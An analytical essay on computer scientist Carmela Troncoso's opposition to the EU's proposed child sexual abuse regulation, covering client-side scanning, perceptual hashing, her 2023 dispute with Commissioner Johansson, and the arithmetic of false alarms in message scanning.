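# Carmela Troncoso's opposition to the EU child sexual abuse regulation ("chat control")

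## The proposed law and how Troncoso came to oppose it

Carmela Troncoso is a Spanish computer scientist who works on privacy engineering, which means designing computer systems to work with as little information about their users as possible. She is one of the leading scientific opponents of the CSA Regulation, a law against child sexual abuse that the European Commission proposed on 11 May 2022 and that critics call "chat control". Under the Commission's text, a court or an independent authority could have ordered online services, including private messaging apps, to search their users' content for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for grooming, which means adults' approaches to children for sexual purposes. Troncoso shares the law's aim but argues that the searches would miss much of the abuse material and grooming and flag many innocent people, and that the technology needed to carry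 them out would make everyone's communications less safe.

### What the Commission's text required

Companies were scanning messages long before anyone proposed requiring it. *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), a letter from supporters of the law published by Terre des Hommes, dates the practice to at least 2009. In July 2021, the EU's interim regulation temporarily exempted such scanning from some rules on the confidentiality of communications, allowing providers to scan without requiring them to. The exemption was due to expire on 3 August 2024, but the EU later extended it to April 2026. According to *Chat Control*, a web page by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, only unencrypted American services such as Gmail, Snapchat and Xbox used it.

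The European Commission thought this far too little. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) cites figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse to which American companies must report child sexual abuse material. NCMEC received over 21 million reports in 2020, more than a million of them relating to EU countries, and about 29.4 million in 2021. A handful of companies sent the vast majority, while many others did nothing. The Commission also held that the legislator, not companies, should decide whether people's messages are searched, because the intrusion is so serious.

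The proposed law set out a compulsory scheme that began with a risk assessment. Every provider of a hosting service (one that stores users' content) or an interpersonal communications service (messaging, e-mail, the chat function in a game) would have had to assess how likely offenders were to use each of its services for child sexual abuse. For grooming, the provider had to consider whether children used the service, whether adults could search for them there, and whether users could contact one another directly and exchange pictures in private. Nearly every messaging app allows direct contact and private picture sharing, so few could have reported no risk.

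The provider then had to reduce the risk, for instance by changing its moderation, its recommendation system or the way the service worked. If it found a risk of grooming, it also had to verify or estimate its users' ages. It had to report all this to a national Coordinating Authority, which could make the provider redo the work.

If a significant risk remained, the authority could seek a detection order, a binding order to scan. It had to show a draft to the provider and to the EU Centre, a new agency the law would have set up, and the provider had to submit a plan of the technology and safeguards it meant to use. A court or an independent administrative authority could issue the order only if it found evidence of significant risk and concluded that the reasons for the order outweighed the harm to the rights of everyone affected. If the risk was limited to one part of a service, the order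 had to be too.

An order could cover one or more of three targets, on terms that grew stricter as the search grew more intrusive:

- Known material means images and videos that an authority has already confirmed as CSAM. The order required evidence that people had used the service "to an appreciable extent" to spread such material in the past twelve months, and could run for up to 24 months.
- New material means likely CSAM that no authority has yet confirmed. Here the service, unless it carried live transmissions, must already have been under an order for known material and have sent in a significant number of reports. The limit was again 24 months.
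- Grooming orders could cover only conversations in which at least one user was under 17, and could last no more than 12 months. The provider also had to consult the data protection authority beforehand.

The Commission had considered limiting detection to known material but decided against it because such images may have been in circulation for years, so finding another copy does little for a child who is being abused now. New images can lead the police to that child, and detecting grooming early may prevent the abuse. This is the strongest part of the Commission's reasoning, but it acknowledged that grooming detection is generally the most intrusive of the three kinds of detection, because software has to go through the text of private conversations.

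Reporting was the last stage. A provider that learned of possible abuse on its service, through an order or otherwise, would have had to send the EU Centre the content and what it knew about the user's identity and location. The Centre was to discard manifestly unfounded reports and pass the rest to Europol and the national police.

The signatories of the Terre des Hommes letter hold that major parts of the law merely make existing practice permanent and more accountable. Apart from the compulsion, that is a fair description for a service like Gmail, but a poor one for services that had never been able to scan. The Commission wanted detection "regardless of the technologies used". It called end-to-end encryption an important tool and let providers choose the detection method, but it did not exempt encrypted services.

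### Searching messages that the provider cannot read

In *More monitoring, but not more protection*, a Max Planck Society interview from a later stage of the negotiations, Troncoso explains the difficulty by comparing end-to-end encrypted messaging with e-mail. Most e-mail services encrypt a message on its way to the provider's server and again on its way to the recipient. The provider can read the message on the server, and many providers scan it there. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, the sender's phone encrypts the message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company that relays it cannot search its contents.

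Client-side scanning gets round this by moving the search onto the phone. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, the paper that Troncoso co-wrote before the Commission made its proposal, set out the procedure. For known images it goes roughly like this:

1. The provider chooses a matching algorithm and gives it to the organisation that keeps the collection of illegal images.
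2. That organisation runs the algorithm over its collection and returns a list of fingerprints.
3. The provider builds the list into its software, which reaches users' phones as an ordinary update.
4. Before the app encrypts a picture, or after it decrypts one, the scanner computes the picture's fingerprint and compares it with the list.
5. If there is a match, the picture is likely to go through a second automated check on a server and perhaps to a human reviewer. Confirmed matches may then go to the police.
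6. The organisation revises the list from time to time, and further updates carry it to the phones.

Scanning on a company's server follows almost the same steps, except that the list and the comparison never leave the company's machines.

The fingerprint is a perceptual hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from an image. The *Joint statement of scientists and researchers* (2023), which Troncoso signed, sets two requirements for it. The hash must be easy to compute but hard to turn back into the picture, and a small change to the picture must produce only a small change in the hash. An ordinary cryptographic hash fails the second requirement by design. Changing one pixel changes the whole output, so anyone could escape detection by saving the file again. (Troncoso calls the hashes "cryptographic" in her interview, which is imprecise.) Perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's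 PhotoDNA or Apple's NeuralHash are meant to survive resizing and re-encoding, and some also tolerate cropping and rotation.

The phone would store hashes rather than the pictures themselves because possessing the pictures is a crime, and an update containing them would give every user a collection of abuse images. For the same reason, the hashes must be hard to reverse. If somebody can rebuild a picture from its hash, the phone is carrying a poor copy of that picture. Abelson and colleagues cite work by the researcher Neal Krawetz, who showed that PhotoDNA hashes can yield a grey thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels, sometimes enough to recognise a face. Abelson and colleagues judge Apple's shorter hashes much less vulnerable.

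Hashes find only copies or near copies of pictures already in the collection. To find new material, a provider needs a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on illegal and innocent examples to judge whether an unfamiliar item is illegal. Detecting grooming requires similar tools for text. The phone would then carry a model instead of the list, which brings back the problem of leakage, since attackers can sometimes extract training examples from a model. The only real defence that Abelson and colleagues knew of was to keep the model on a trusted server and monitor the queries. They concluded that large parts of the model would have to stay there, which conflicts with the plan's aim of doing the checking on the phone.

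### Troncoso's work before the proposal

Troncoso wrote her doctoral thesis at KU Leuven in Belgium on how to design and analyse privacy technologies. According to the IMDEA Software Institute, her supervisors were Claudia Diaz and Bart Preneel, a cryptographer who later joined her in opposing the Commission's proposal. After her doctorate in 2011, she worked at Gradiant, a Spanish research centre for telecommunications, and then at IMDEA. In 2017 she moved to the Security and Privacy Engineering Laboratory (SPRING Lab) at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. According to her Max Planck Society profile, she has been a scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum since 1 March 2025.

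The lab both builds systems and tests other people's claims. In announcing a prize for her, EPFL (2022) mentions tools that let journalists share documents without exposing their sources, and her team's finding that encrypted DNS, which hides the websites a person looks up, falls far short of protecting users. She became more widely known in 2020 for her work on SwissCovid, the Swiss contact-tracing app (EPFL, *It wouldn't hurt those shaping our future to be a little paranoid*). The lab designed such warnings to alert people who had been near an infected person without revealing anyone's identity or behaviour to a third party. She objects to client-side scanning because the software reports on the phone's owner, and her work on contact tracing makes it hard to read her opposition as a dislike of putting software on phones for a public purpose.

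*Bugs in our Pockets* was a response to Apple, which announced in August 2021 that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known CSAM. This was the first concrete design for client-side scanning. Troncoso published the paper on 15 October with thirteen others, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. They already cited a September 2020 Commission draft on detecting abuse in end-to-end encrypted messages, and noted that the EU had also spoken of terrorism and organised crime.

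They argue that scanning on a phone is more invasive than scanning on a server. A server search covers what people have chosen to send or store through a company, while a scanner on the phone could reach everything on it, including notes the owner never meant to share. Only a policy decision would limit the scanner to pictures being sent, and a software update could remove that limit. They call this "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", and want the law to treat it like wiretapping. They also warn that, because nobody may publish the illegal images, users cannot check the list of images the scanner looks for, and a government or a corrupt insider could add a picture of a protest.

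"Bugs in Our Pockets" also found no good place to put the scanner. If it sits in one app, offenders can switch to another. If it sits in the operating system, it has the powers of the spyware that police install on a suspect's phone, and a criminal could gain those powers by exploiting a bug in it. The paper gives the example of Green Dam, a filter that China ordered onto new computers from 2009. The government advertised it as a block on pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", and a flaw in it allowed any website a user visited to take over the computer. The paper found no design that would help the police much without putting innocent people's privacy and security at undue risk.

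This argument is based on design and precedent, without measurements from a large working system. The claim that a government would widen the list is a prediction, and Green Dam is weak evidence for it in Europe because it came from a state that already wanted censorship. There is much stronger support for the claim that nothing technical would stop a government from widening the list, and that is enough to require proof that the law's safeguards would.

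On those safeguards, the paper adopts a principle from a 2019 study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the authorities should be able to search a phone only after due legal process, such as a warrant. The European Commission's later text only partly meets this standard. A detection order does come from a court or an independent authority, but it is directed at a service, and the people whose messages it exposes need not be under suspicion. The Commission did provide for orders limited to particular users or groups where these can be isolated, but it is unclear how often that would be possible on an ordinary messaging app.

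In EPFL's *Client-side scanning is like bugs in our pockets*, Troncoso said that keeping the encryption in place creates "a false sense of security" because the phone scans content before encrypting it.

### The letter of July 2023

Some of Troncoso's co-authors opposed the EU proposal soon after it appeared. On 12 May 2022, a day after the Commission published it, Jon Callas and Susan Landau signed ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022), together with civil liberties groups, companies and other experts. The statement quotes *Bugs in our Pockets*, but Troncoso is not among the listed signatories. Another co-author, Ross Anderson, attacked the proposal that year in a Stockholm lecture, Digital Futures' *Client-side scanning or Child Protection?*. Troncoso's first recorded involvement in the dispute was the joint statement of 4 July 2023, more than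 a year after the proposal was published.

The signatories addressed it to the members of the European Parliament and to the member states in the Council, the two bodies that had to agree on the law. They gave a "professional recommendation as scientists that such a proposal be not taken forward", arguing that the detection technology was deeply flawed and that scanning on phones would undermine encryption. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), writing on the news site Euronews, put the original count at more than 300 scientists from 32 countries. By noon on 31 July, the count had reached 465, from 38 countries. The organisers asked new signatories for a doctorate or a demonstrated research record, but not all the signatories specialised in detecting images or text.

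The letter has no named author, but Troncoso is listed first among its thirteen press contacts, followed by Preneel, and the two write in Euronews that "we released" it. She was therefore an organiser and a spokeswoman. Because hundreds of people signed the letter, it is evidence of what she was willing to defend alongside them, but not necessarily of her own wording. The Euronews article is closer to her own voice, since only she and Preneel signed it. They wrote it within two weeks of the letter, after Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, had published a reply.

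## Troncoso's dispute with the Commission over encryption and child protection

That Euronews article, published on 17 July, was the last of three short texts in which Troncoso and Preneel publicly argued with Johansson, then the EU's commissioner for home affairs. Each side left some of the other's best points unanswered, and readers need evidence from other people to judge who was right.

### The exchange of July 2023

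On 4 July, the day they released the open letter, Troncoso and Preneel argued in *Detecting child sexual abuse material shouldn't be done at any cost*, published by Euronews, that the Commission's plan had technical flaws that could not be fixed. They said offenders could easily evade the tools for finding known images, while the tools for detecting new images and grooming would wrongly flag innocent exchanges. They cited a father who lost his Google account after sending pictures of his daughter to a medical professional. They compared scanning on phones to spyware and said it would create a weakness that others could exploit. Once in place, they argued, scanning would probably be extended to terrorism, organised crime and lesser offences. They proposed making it much easier for users to complain about abuse. They also saw no realistic way to improve detection substantially "in the next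 decades", but gave no argument for this bold forecast about machine learning.

Johansson responded on 10 July in a European Commission blog post, *EUvsChildSexualAbuse* (2023). She compared Troncoso and Preneel's article with one by Bob Shilling, a survivor of child abuse who once headed Interpol's work on crimes against children. She said Shilling had written about real children while the scientists wrote about "technical hypotheticals". She also accused them of presenting detection as new and of repeating a myth that the problem is only teenagers sending each other pictures. The article supports neither charge. It mentions a teenager's photo as one example of a false alarm and nowhere describes detection itself as new.

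In their rejoinder, Troncoso and Preneel complained that Johansson was attacking "strawmen". They wrote that companies could scan for known images only because some services lacked end-to-end encryption, so the law would indeed change things by forcing encrypted services to switch the encryption off or scan their users' phones. They were willing to believe that Johansson had good intentions but expected others to extend the scanning later. They ended by declaring that her failure to answer showed she knew the law could not succeed. They had no evidence for this claim, which was no fairer than her remark that they had made only a "token reference" to fighting abuse.

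On 26 September that year, Troncoso spoke in Brussels to an audience that included EU policymakers and journalists. The event was held by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of human rights organisations that campaigned against the law. According to EDRi's *Event summary* (2023), she told them that the technology the drafters had imagined does not exist and never will, and that they should tackle the causes of abuse instead.

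### The case for the law

Johansson's best argument was the record of existing detection. Companies had been scanning for more than ten years, and in 2022 their scanning produced 1.5 million reports concerning the EU, with five million images and videos. Seventy percent came from chats, e-mails and other messages. In some member states, she wrote, such reports started up to 80 percent of investigations. Abuse happens in private and children are often too frightened to tell anyone, but abusers share the pictures on ordinary messaging services, where companies can find them. She argued that scanning had not transformed anyone's privacy, and that the new law would add restraints because detection orders would be a last resort.

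Johansson also warned that without the law, all this detection would become illegal in 2024, when the interim regulation was due to lapse. But according to EDRi's *Commissioner Johansson cannot be trusted with the EU's proposed CSA Regulation*, her own department had told the German government in writing that the interim regulation could be extended. The EU later extended it.

Many child-protection organisations backed the Commission. The signatories of a letter published by Terre des Hommes cited the period before the interim regulation took effect, when several companies suspended their scanning and the total number of reports fell by 58 percent. The signatories included academics who study child abuse and the heads of national charities, but also firms with a commercial interest in detection software.

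Eurochild's *Don't look away* also argues that the law would restrict scanning, because companies that scan voluntarily need no permission, whereas a detection order would require a finding of risk and outside approval. That is plausible for a service that already scans everything, but any order would make Signal scan more than before. The argument deserved an answer from Troncoso, but she and Preneel discussed none of the safeguards in either article.

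The best technical defence of client-side scanning came from Britain a year earlier. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson held senior technical posts at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its cybersecurity arm, though they stressed that they were not stating government policy. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) complain that the debate has focused on offenders sharing known images. They distinguish seven kinds of online abuse, including grooming, live-streamed abuse directed by a paying viewer, and teenagers' consensual exchange of nude pictures, and argue that each needs its own remedy. They find no reason why engineers could not build client-side scanning safely for many of these situations.

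Levy and Robinson's most attractive proposal concerns grooming. A language model would run entirely on the child's phone, warn the child when a conversation became dangerous, and suggest reporting it. The provider would see the conversation only if the child chose to report it. Troncoso's co-author Ross Anderson wrote a hostile response, *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), but allowed that an alarm under the user's control might well be lawful. The Commission's text, however, required a provider that detected possible grooming under an order to report it to the EU Centre whether or not the child agreed, so Levy and Robinson's proposal does little to defend the law that Johansson was proposing.

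### What end-to-end encryption promises

Johansson's post does not mention encryption, which was central to the scientists' complaint. She came closest when she called the proposal "technology neutral", meaning that it imposed no particular detection tool. The Commission kept to this position in February 2024, when a spokesperson told Brussels Signal that the proposal "neither incentivises nor discourages" the use of end-to-end encryption (*Encryption and child sexual material*, 2024).

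Leaving the choice of tool open does not answer the objection, because an order would still leave WhatsApp with only bad choices, changing its encryption or scanning its users' phones. EDRi cites a study from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law that came to the same conclusion.

Levy and Robinson themselves reject the obvious third option, metadata (who contacts whom, when and how often), as a general substitute. Metadata can expose suspicious behaviour, such as a new account writing to many children who mostly ignore it. But the police would learn only that somebody was probably doing something wrong, without an explanation or any evidence, and could rarely justify an arrest or surveillance on that basis. So Troncoso and Preneel described a real choice, and most technical supporters of the law accept scanning on the phone as the answer.

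Whether scanning messages before they are encrypted breaks encryption depends on what one thinks encryption is for. Johansson told members of the European Parliament in late 2022 that she did not think the proposal broke it. The Terre des Hommes signatories went further and wrote that encryption "is not threatened in any way whatsoever", because the tools look for signs of abuse before a message enters "the encrypted tunnel". They are right if encryption means scrambling a message between two phones, since someone who taps the line still can't read it. In the journal version of *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson and colleagues describe supporters as offering this kind of protection, privacy "in the sense of unimpeded end-to-end encryption".

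In her later interview with the Max Planck Society, Troncoso agrees that the encryption "remains in place" under client-side scanning, but says its protection disappears once anyone besides the sender and the recipient can access the content. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, also focuses on what encryption guarantees to users. CDT's *Outside Looking In* (2021) concludes that user reports and metadata analysis are most likely to preserve those guarantees, and that other ways of detecting content undermine them.

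Johansson told the parliamentarians that WhatsApp already carries out detection in encrypted messages, since it checks for malicious links, and the Terre des Hommes signatories make a similar argument. But a link check only warns the user, as EDRi points out, while a scanner working under a detection order would report the user to somebody else. Levy and Robinson's grooming alarm, like the link check, only warns the user, which is why it is so much easier to accept.

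Troncoso's claim that the protection disappears is too strong for most messages, because when the scanner compares a picture with the list and finds no match, nobody else learns what the picture shows. But no user can be sure of this, since nobody outside can inspect the list, and strangers may look at any picture the scanner flags, rightly or wrongly. People choose an encrypted app to keep their conversations private, and few of them care about the cipher itself. By that standard, Troncoso has the stronger argument. The Commission's claim to neither encourage nor discourage encryption is also doubtful, because a company that encrypts would have to build a scanner into its users' phones, while a company that does not could go on searching its own servers.

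The same point limits what Johansson could prove from ten years of scanning, because that record comes from messages that companies could read and reveals little about the risks of scanning on phones. But if a service adopts end-to-end encryption, most of the reports that came from reading its messages will stop, and Troncoso and Preneel never explained what would replace them. Troncoso has since said, correctly, that encryption prevents anyone from measuring how much abuse material passes through encrypted services, which is what worries the law's supporters. The voluntary scanning rules that the EU revived in 2026 exempt end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*.

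### Whether scanning could spread to other crimes

Johansson wrote that it was "legally and technically impossible" to use the law for anything except child sexual abuse. The legal claim fairly describes the draft, under which companies could search only for offences defined in a 2011 EU directive, using indicators supplied by the EU Centre. But Troncoso and Preneel expected lawmakers to change the law, not companies to break it, and no regulation can prevent a later parliament from amending it.

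Fingerprint matching works for any picture, not just abuse images, and users cannot check what is on the list of fingerprints. Johansson argued that child abuse is the only crime in which "the content is the crime", but Pfefferkorn (2022) notes in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* that companies already commonly match files against lists of copyrighted and terrorist material as well as abuse images.

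Those are companies' own choices and do not prove that governments would widen a compulsory scheme. Better evidence for that comes from Europol, the EU's police agency. In July 2022, weeks after the Commission published its proposal, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, met Monique Pariat, the Commission's most senior home affairs official. The news site Balkan Insight obtained the minutes and reported that Europol had asked for unfiltered access to the data from the scanning and wanted the technology applied to other crimes, according to Techdirt's *Europol Tells EU Commission*. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* quotes the minutes as recording that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement".

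Troncoso and Preneel had predicted that the police would ask for more once the law was in force, but Europol had already asked a year before Johansson declared such uses impossible. According to EDRi's summary, the Commission replied that Europol should be "realistic" about what to expect, "given the many sensitivities around the proposal". EDRi presents this as tactical caution, but it could equally have been a polite refusal, and the Commission did not add other crimes to its proposal. The minutes therefore show that Europol pressed the Commission, but not that it would have succeeded.

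There are other signs of pressure for uses beyond child protection. Anderson observes that Britain's Online Safety Bill, which Parliament was considering at about the same time, already mentioned terrorism. CDSL's *The “Encryption Challenge” faced by LEAs in Criminal Investigations* (2025) describes how the Commission's 2025 internal security strategy, ProtectEU, treated access to encrypted data as a key challenge for law enforcement generally. Even *Child safety and end-to-end encryption*, a post on the site of the child-protection group WeProtect Global Alliance, calls the fear of pressure for other uses reasonable and valid, though it argues that engineers can solve or ease the problem.

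Levy and Robinson concede that users currently cannot prove which images a scanner is looking for, and propose that child-protection organisations around the world maintain one consistent list. Cryptographic checks would guarantee that the list held only abuse images, and the organisations would vouch for it publicly and let auditors examine it in private. This would make it much harder for an official to secretly add a political picture. It could not stop a parliament from openly ordering a second list, and it offers less help with classifiers, which have no list for an auditor to examine.

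Troncoso and Preneel had also warned that less democratic governments would demand the same technology to find criticism of themselves. Johansson did not reply to this. Her legal limits would bind companies in the EU, but a government elsewhere could point out that a company had already built the scanner and insist that it search for material on the government's own list.

### User reports and prevention as alternatives

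In their first article, Troncoso and Preneel wrote that complaints from users are known to be an effective way of finding new abuse material, but they cited no evidence. Johansson called the idea "woefully inadequate" because 40 percent of the seven million images in Interpol's database show babies and toddlers, and usually only the perpetrators see such pictures. Babies cannot report abuse, and men who exchange the pictures will not report each other. The rejoinder does not return to user reporting, which makes this the most important objection that Troncoso and Preneel left unanswered.

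In 2021 Pfefferkorn surveyed online services about how they find different kinds of abuse, and analysed answers from 13 people whose services included WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and some very small websites. They agreed strongly that automated scanning was the most useful way to find images of child sexual abuse. For most other kinds of abuse they preferred user reports, though they agreed much less about grooming. The survey was small and recorded opinions, so it cannot establish how well either method works. But it suggests that Johansson's case was strongest for images and weaker for grooming, where the Commission wanted its most intrusive searches.

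A groomed child can at least use the report button, but the Terre des Hommes signatories point out that many children do not realise what is happening to them and that the abuser may be a parent. The signatories welcome better reporting tools but consider them insufficient. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors* also asks for reporting without barriers, and blames companies for failing to moderate their services.

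The British figures that Levy and Robinson give are a better guide to what scanning achieves than the global total of 29.4 million reports, which they regard as easy to misread. In 2021 the National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from industry and passed 20,038 on to investigators. The agency attributes more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary police interviews to such reports, and says that the police safeguarded or protected over 8,700 children as a result. Levy and Robinson could not establish how many convictions followed.

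Anderson guessed that the reports led to about 750 prosecutions, under 3 percent of the British total for indecent images, and complained that "safeguarded" can mean anything from taking a child into care to cautioning a parent. His guess is rough, and prosecutions are a poor measure of how many children were helped. Even if only a fraction of the 8,700 were in serious danger, protecting them is a large benefit, and Troncoso and Preneel did not weigh it in either article.

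The 58 percent drop that the law's supporters cite is good evidence that scanning generates reports, but it does not show how many of the lost reports would have helped a child. In *Procedural Trick Before Summer Recess Pushes EU Parliament Towards Capitulation*, the campaigner Patrick Breyer says that the German government had confirmed no unusual fall in reports after the interim regulation lapsed in April 2026. He also says that companies kept scanning, in which case there was no reason to expect a fall. He makes a stronger point when he cites official EU figures that over 60 percent of reports come from public posts and cloud storage, which the interim regulation does not cover. Johansson put the share from messages at 70 percent for 2022. If both are right, scanning private messages now contributes a much smaller share of reports than when she wrote.

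Scanning on phones would also be weakest in the case Johansson used against user reports, that of men who share pictures of babies. Levy and Robinson expect offenders who exchange pictures with one another to install modified apps that do not report accurately. They think engineers could make this harder, and they note that the problem hardly arises with grooming, since the child has no reason to tamper with the app. Server scanning does not have this weakness, so Johansson's argument supports searching unencrypted services better than extending the search to encrypted ones.

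Troncoso and Preneel called for investment in social services to prevent abuse, and claimed that child abuse happens in the real world while online services "are used only to spread the material". This is wrong, because offenders also persuade children online to send explicit pictures and then blackmail them for more, and others pay to direct abuse over a live stream. In her Max Planck Society interview, Troncoso calls more specifically for education about consent and online safety, comprehensive sex education, and hotlines whose staff know how to deal with trauma. She says that United Nations bodies and similar organisations recommend these measures, but gives no results from them.

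As evidence for looking beyond the internet, Anderson cites a 2017 Canadian survey of 150 people whose abusers had recorded the abuse and put it online. Where there were several offenders, the main one was a family member in 82 percent of cases, and a lone offender was a relative about half the time. Anderson concludes that local police and social workers matter more than software. But the same figures also support Johansson's position, because a child abused by a parent may have nobody at home to turn to, and a picture found online may be what alerts the police.

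Child-protection groups disagree about the regulation. The German Child Protection Association told a parliamentary hearing that it "goes too far in key points" and opposed screening private messages, according to Patrick Breyer's *Chat control/Child Sexual Abuse Regulation expert hearing*. EDRi's *Is this the most criticised draft EU law of all time?* lists the Portuguese Association for Victim Support among the groups that warned of mass surveillance and a lack of evidence that the plan would work.

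## How often scanning would accuse innocent people

Johansson promised that false alarms would never reach the police, while the scientists predicted enormous numbers of them. Neither side had shown how accurate the scanners would be, and the scientists' predictions differ by a factor of several hundred.

### The scientists' estimates

According to the open letter of July 2023, which the German news site netzpolitik.org reprinted in *Chatkontrolle ist der falsche Weg*, scanning the messages people in the EU exchange through just one app provider would generate "millions of errors every day". Scanning billions of images, videos, texts and audio messages a day would, by the letter's estimate, produce false positives "in the hundreds of millions". On the day the letter came out, Troncoso and Preneel gave a much lower figure in Euronews, "on the order of a million messages per day".

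They did not explain these numbers, but the error rates they imply can be roughly calculated. Hundreds of millions of mistakes among billions of items means the software wrongly flags about one innocent item in ten. Even a generous reading, 200 million mistakes among nine billion items, gives more than 2 percent. A million mistakes a day implies a much lower error rate, 0.1 percent if the software scans a billion messages a day and 0.01 percent if it scans ten billion. The one-app estimate of two million errors among a billion messages gives 0.2 percent, which is closer to the Euronews figure.

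The letter's two estimates are also hard to reconcile. The signatories present the second as following from the first, but millions of errors would become hundreds of millions only if Europe had about a hundred apps of the same size. The figures may describe different tools, since the larger one covers text and audio, while Troncoso and Preneel gave theirs just after discussing known images. If so, they should have told their readers.

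The director of IT at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, asked in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* what the signatories had based their estimate on, given their complaint that nobody had openly evaluated the detectors. The director also objected that they demanded an "acceptable" number of errors without defining one. Both objections are fair, though simple arithmetic gives an idea of what "acceptable" would have to mean.

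### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly false alarms

People on both sides of the debate confuse a detector's false positive rate, which is the share of innocent items it flags, with its share of wrong alerts, which is the share of flagged items that are innocent. The two can differ enormously.

Let p be the share of items that are illegal, s the share of illegal items that the detector finds, and f the false positive rate. Out of N items, the detector correctly flags psN and wrongly flags (1 − p)fN. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts removes N, so the share of correct alerts is:

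ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, innocent items outnumber illegal ones so heavily that even a very small f produces more false alarms than correct alerts. As an illustration, suppose that services scan a billion images a day, that one in a million is illegal, and that the detector finds 90 percent of the illegal ones. It then finds 900 of 1,000 illegal images, and the rest depends on f:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
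|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million | 900 | about 1 in 111,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 900 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| One in ten million | 100 | 900 | 90% |

If "acceptable" means that nine alerts in ten are correct, the detector can wrongly flag at most about one innocent image in ten million. Finding more of the illegal images would barely raise that limit, because there are only 1,000 of them.

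The assumption about rarity is realistic. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its second on the interim regulation, Microsoft identified 2.7 in every million items it scanned in 2023 and 2024 as CSAM. LinkedIn found two illegal images among about 25 million images and videos in 2023, and one among about 24 million in 2024. The true shares must be somewhat higher, since no scanner finds everything. But even if one image in 10,000 were illegal, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would make more than nine in ten alerts wrong.

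A scanner can be right about almost every innocent picture and still be wrong in most of its alerts, as LinkedIn's figures illustrate. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn scanned 8 million images and videos from the EU. Its staff reviewed 75 files as potential CSAM and confirmed 31, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023). If the scanner flagged all 75, it was wrong about 44 files out of 8 million, or about one in 180,000, but 59 percent of its alerts were false. The sample of 75 files is very small.

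### Known images

For known images, even the scientists' lowest estimate, a million false alarms per billion images scanned, is far too high. Google told the Commission that human reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that its hash matching flagged in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024, so about 1 percent of its alerts were wrong in the first year and half a percent in the second. Google did not report how much it scanned. If illegal images were as rare on its services as on Microsoft's, its false positive rate would be between one in 30 million and one in 70 million. At that rate, scanning a billion images a day would produce between 15 and 35 false alarms a day.

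The Commission also repeats a much bolder claim about PhotoDNA, that it makes no more than one false match in 50 billion, from the computer scientist Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress. That figure is plausible only for accidental matches between ordinary pictures. It leaves out matches to innocent pictures that somebody wrongly added to the list of illegal ones. *Outcome Report of 2nd Expert Workshop on EU proposed Regulation* (Crocker, Leiser and Witting, 2023) records that experts meeting in Amsterdam discussed this problem, though some thought it extremely rare.

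The figure also leaves out people who try to fool the scanner, and researchers disagree about how easy that is. Steinebach (2024), of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, found that PhotoDNA handles common processing such as compression well, but cropping less well. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) contradicted earlier work by finding that PhotoDNA and its two best-known rivals were significantly robust against deliberate attacks. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about PhotoDNA, showing that people can make an illegal image escape detection or an innocent image match an illegal one.

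This last result deserves the most weight. Deryck and colleagues worked from the first mathematical description of a function that matches PhotoDNA's results on a large set of test images. They then confirmed their findings on PhotoDNA itself. Preneel is not neutral, because he campaigned with Troncoso against the law, but other researchers can check the mathematics.

Troncoso overstates how easy it is to evade image matching when she tells the Max Planck Society that anyone can bypass it "by simply changing a few pixels". PhotoDNA can still match an image after compression, which alters many pixels, so evading it takes a calculated change rather than a random one.

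Forged matches matter more for innocent people than accidental ones. A false positive rate measured on ordinary pictures does not predict what happens when somebody sends out pictures intended to set off the scanner. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection compares this to setting off a false fire alarm, which societies punish without abolishing the fire brigade. The comparison is a reasonable answer to the worry about wasted police time, but a forged match, unlike a false fire alarm, can make a stranger a suspect in a child abuse case.

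A reviewer who opened the forged picture would normally see that it was innocent, so it matters a lot whether anyone does. Crocker and colleagues write that a hash match needs no human review in principle, because somebody has already checked the image on the list. Forged matches undermine that reasoning because the flagged picture is not the one that was checked.

### New images and grooming

Classifiers, which are used to detect new material, make many more mistakes. In both of its reports, the Commission relies on a claim by Thorn, an American non-profit that supplies detection software, that its classifier can reach 99 percent precision. The Commission takes this to mean a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

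But precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and nobody can convert it into a false positive rate without knowing how common illegal images are. The two figures agree only if about one image in ten is illegal, which could be true of a test collection but not of anyone's messaging app. In the illustrative example, where one image in a million is illegal, the same 0.1 percent false positive rate means that about one alert in 1,100 is correct. The Commission's source for the claim is a Thorn announcement from May 2021, which it was still citing in November 2025.

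A false positive rate of 0.1 percent would also produce a million false alarms for every billion images. So Troncoso and Preneel's estimate is far off for known images, but it is about what the Commission's own figure implies for new ones.

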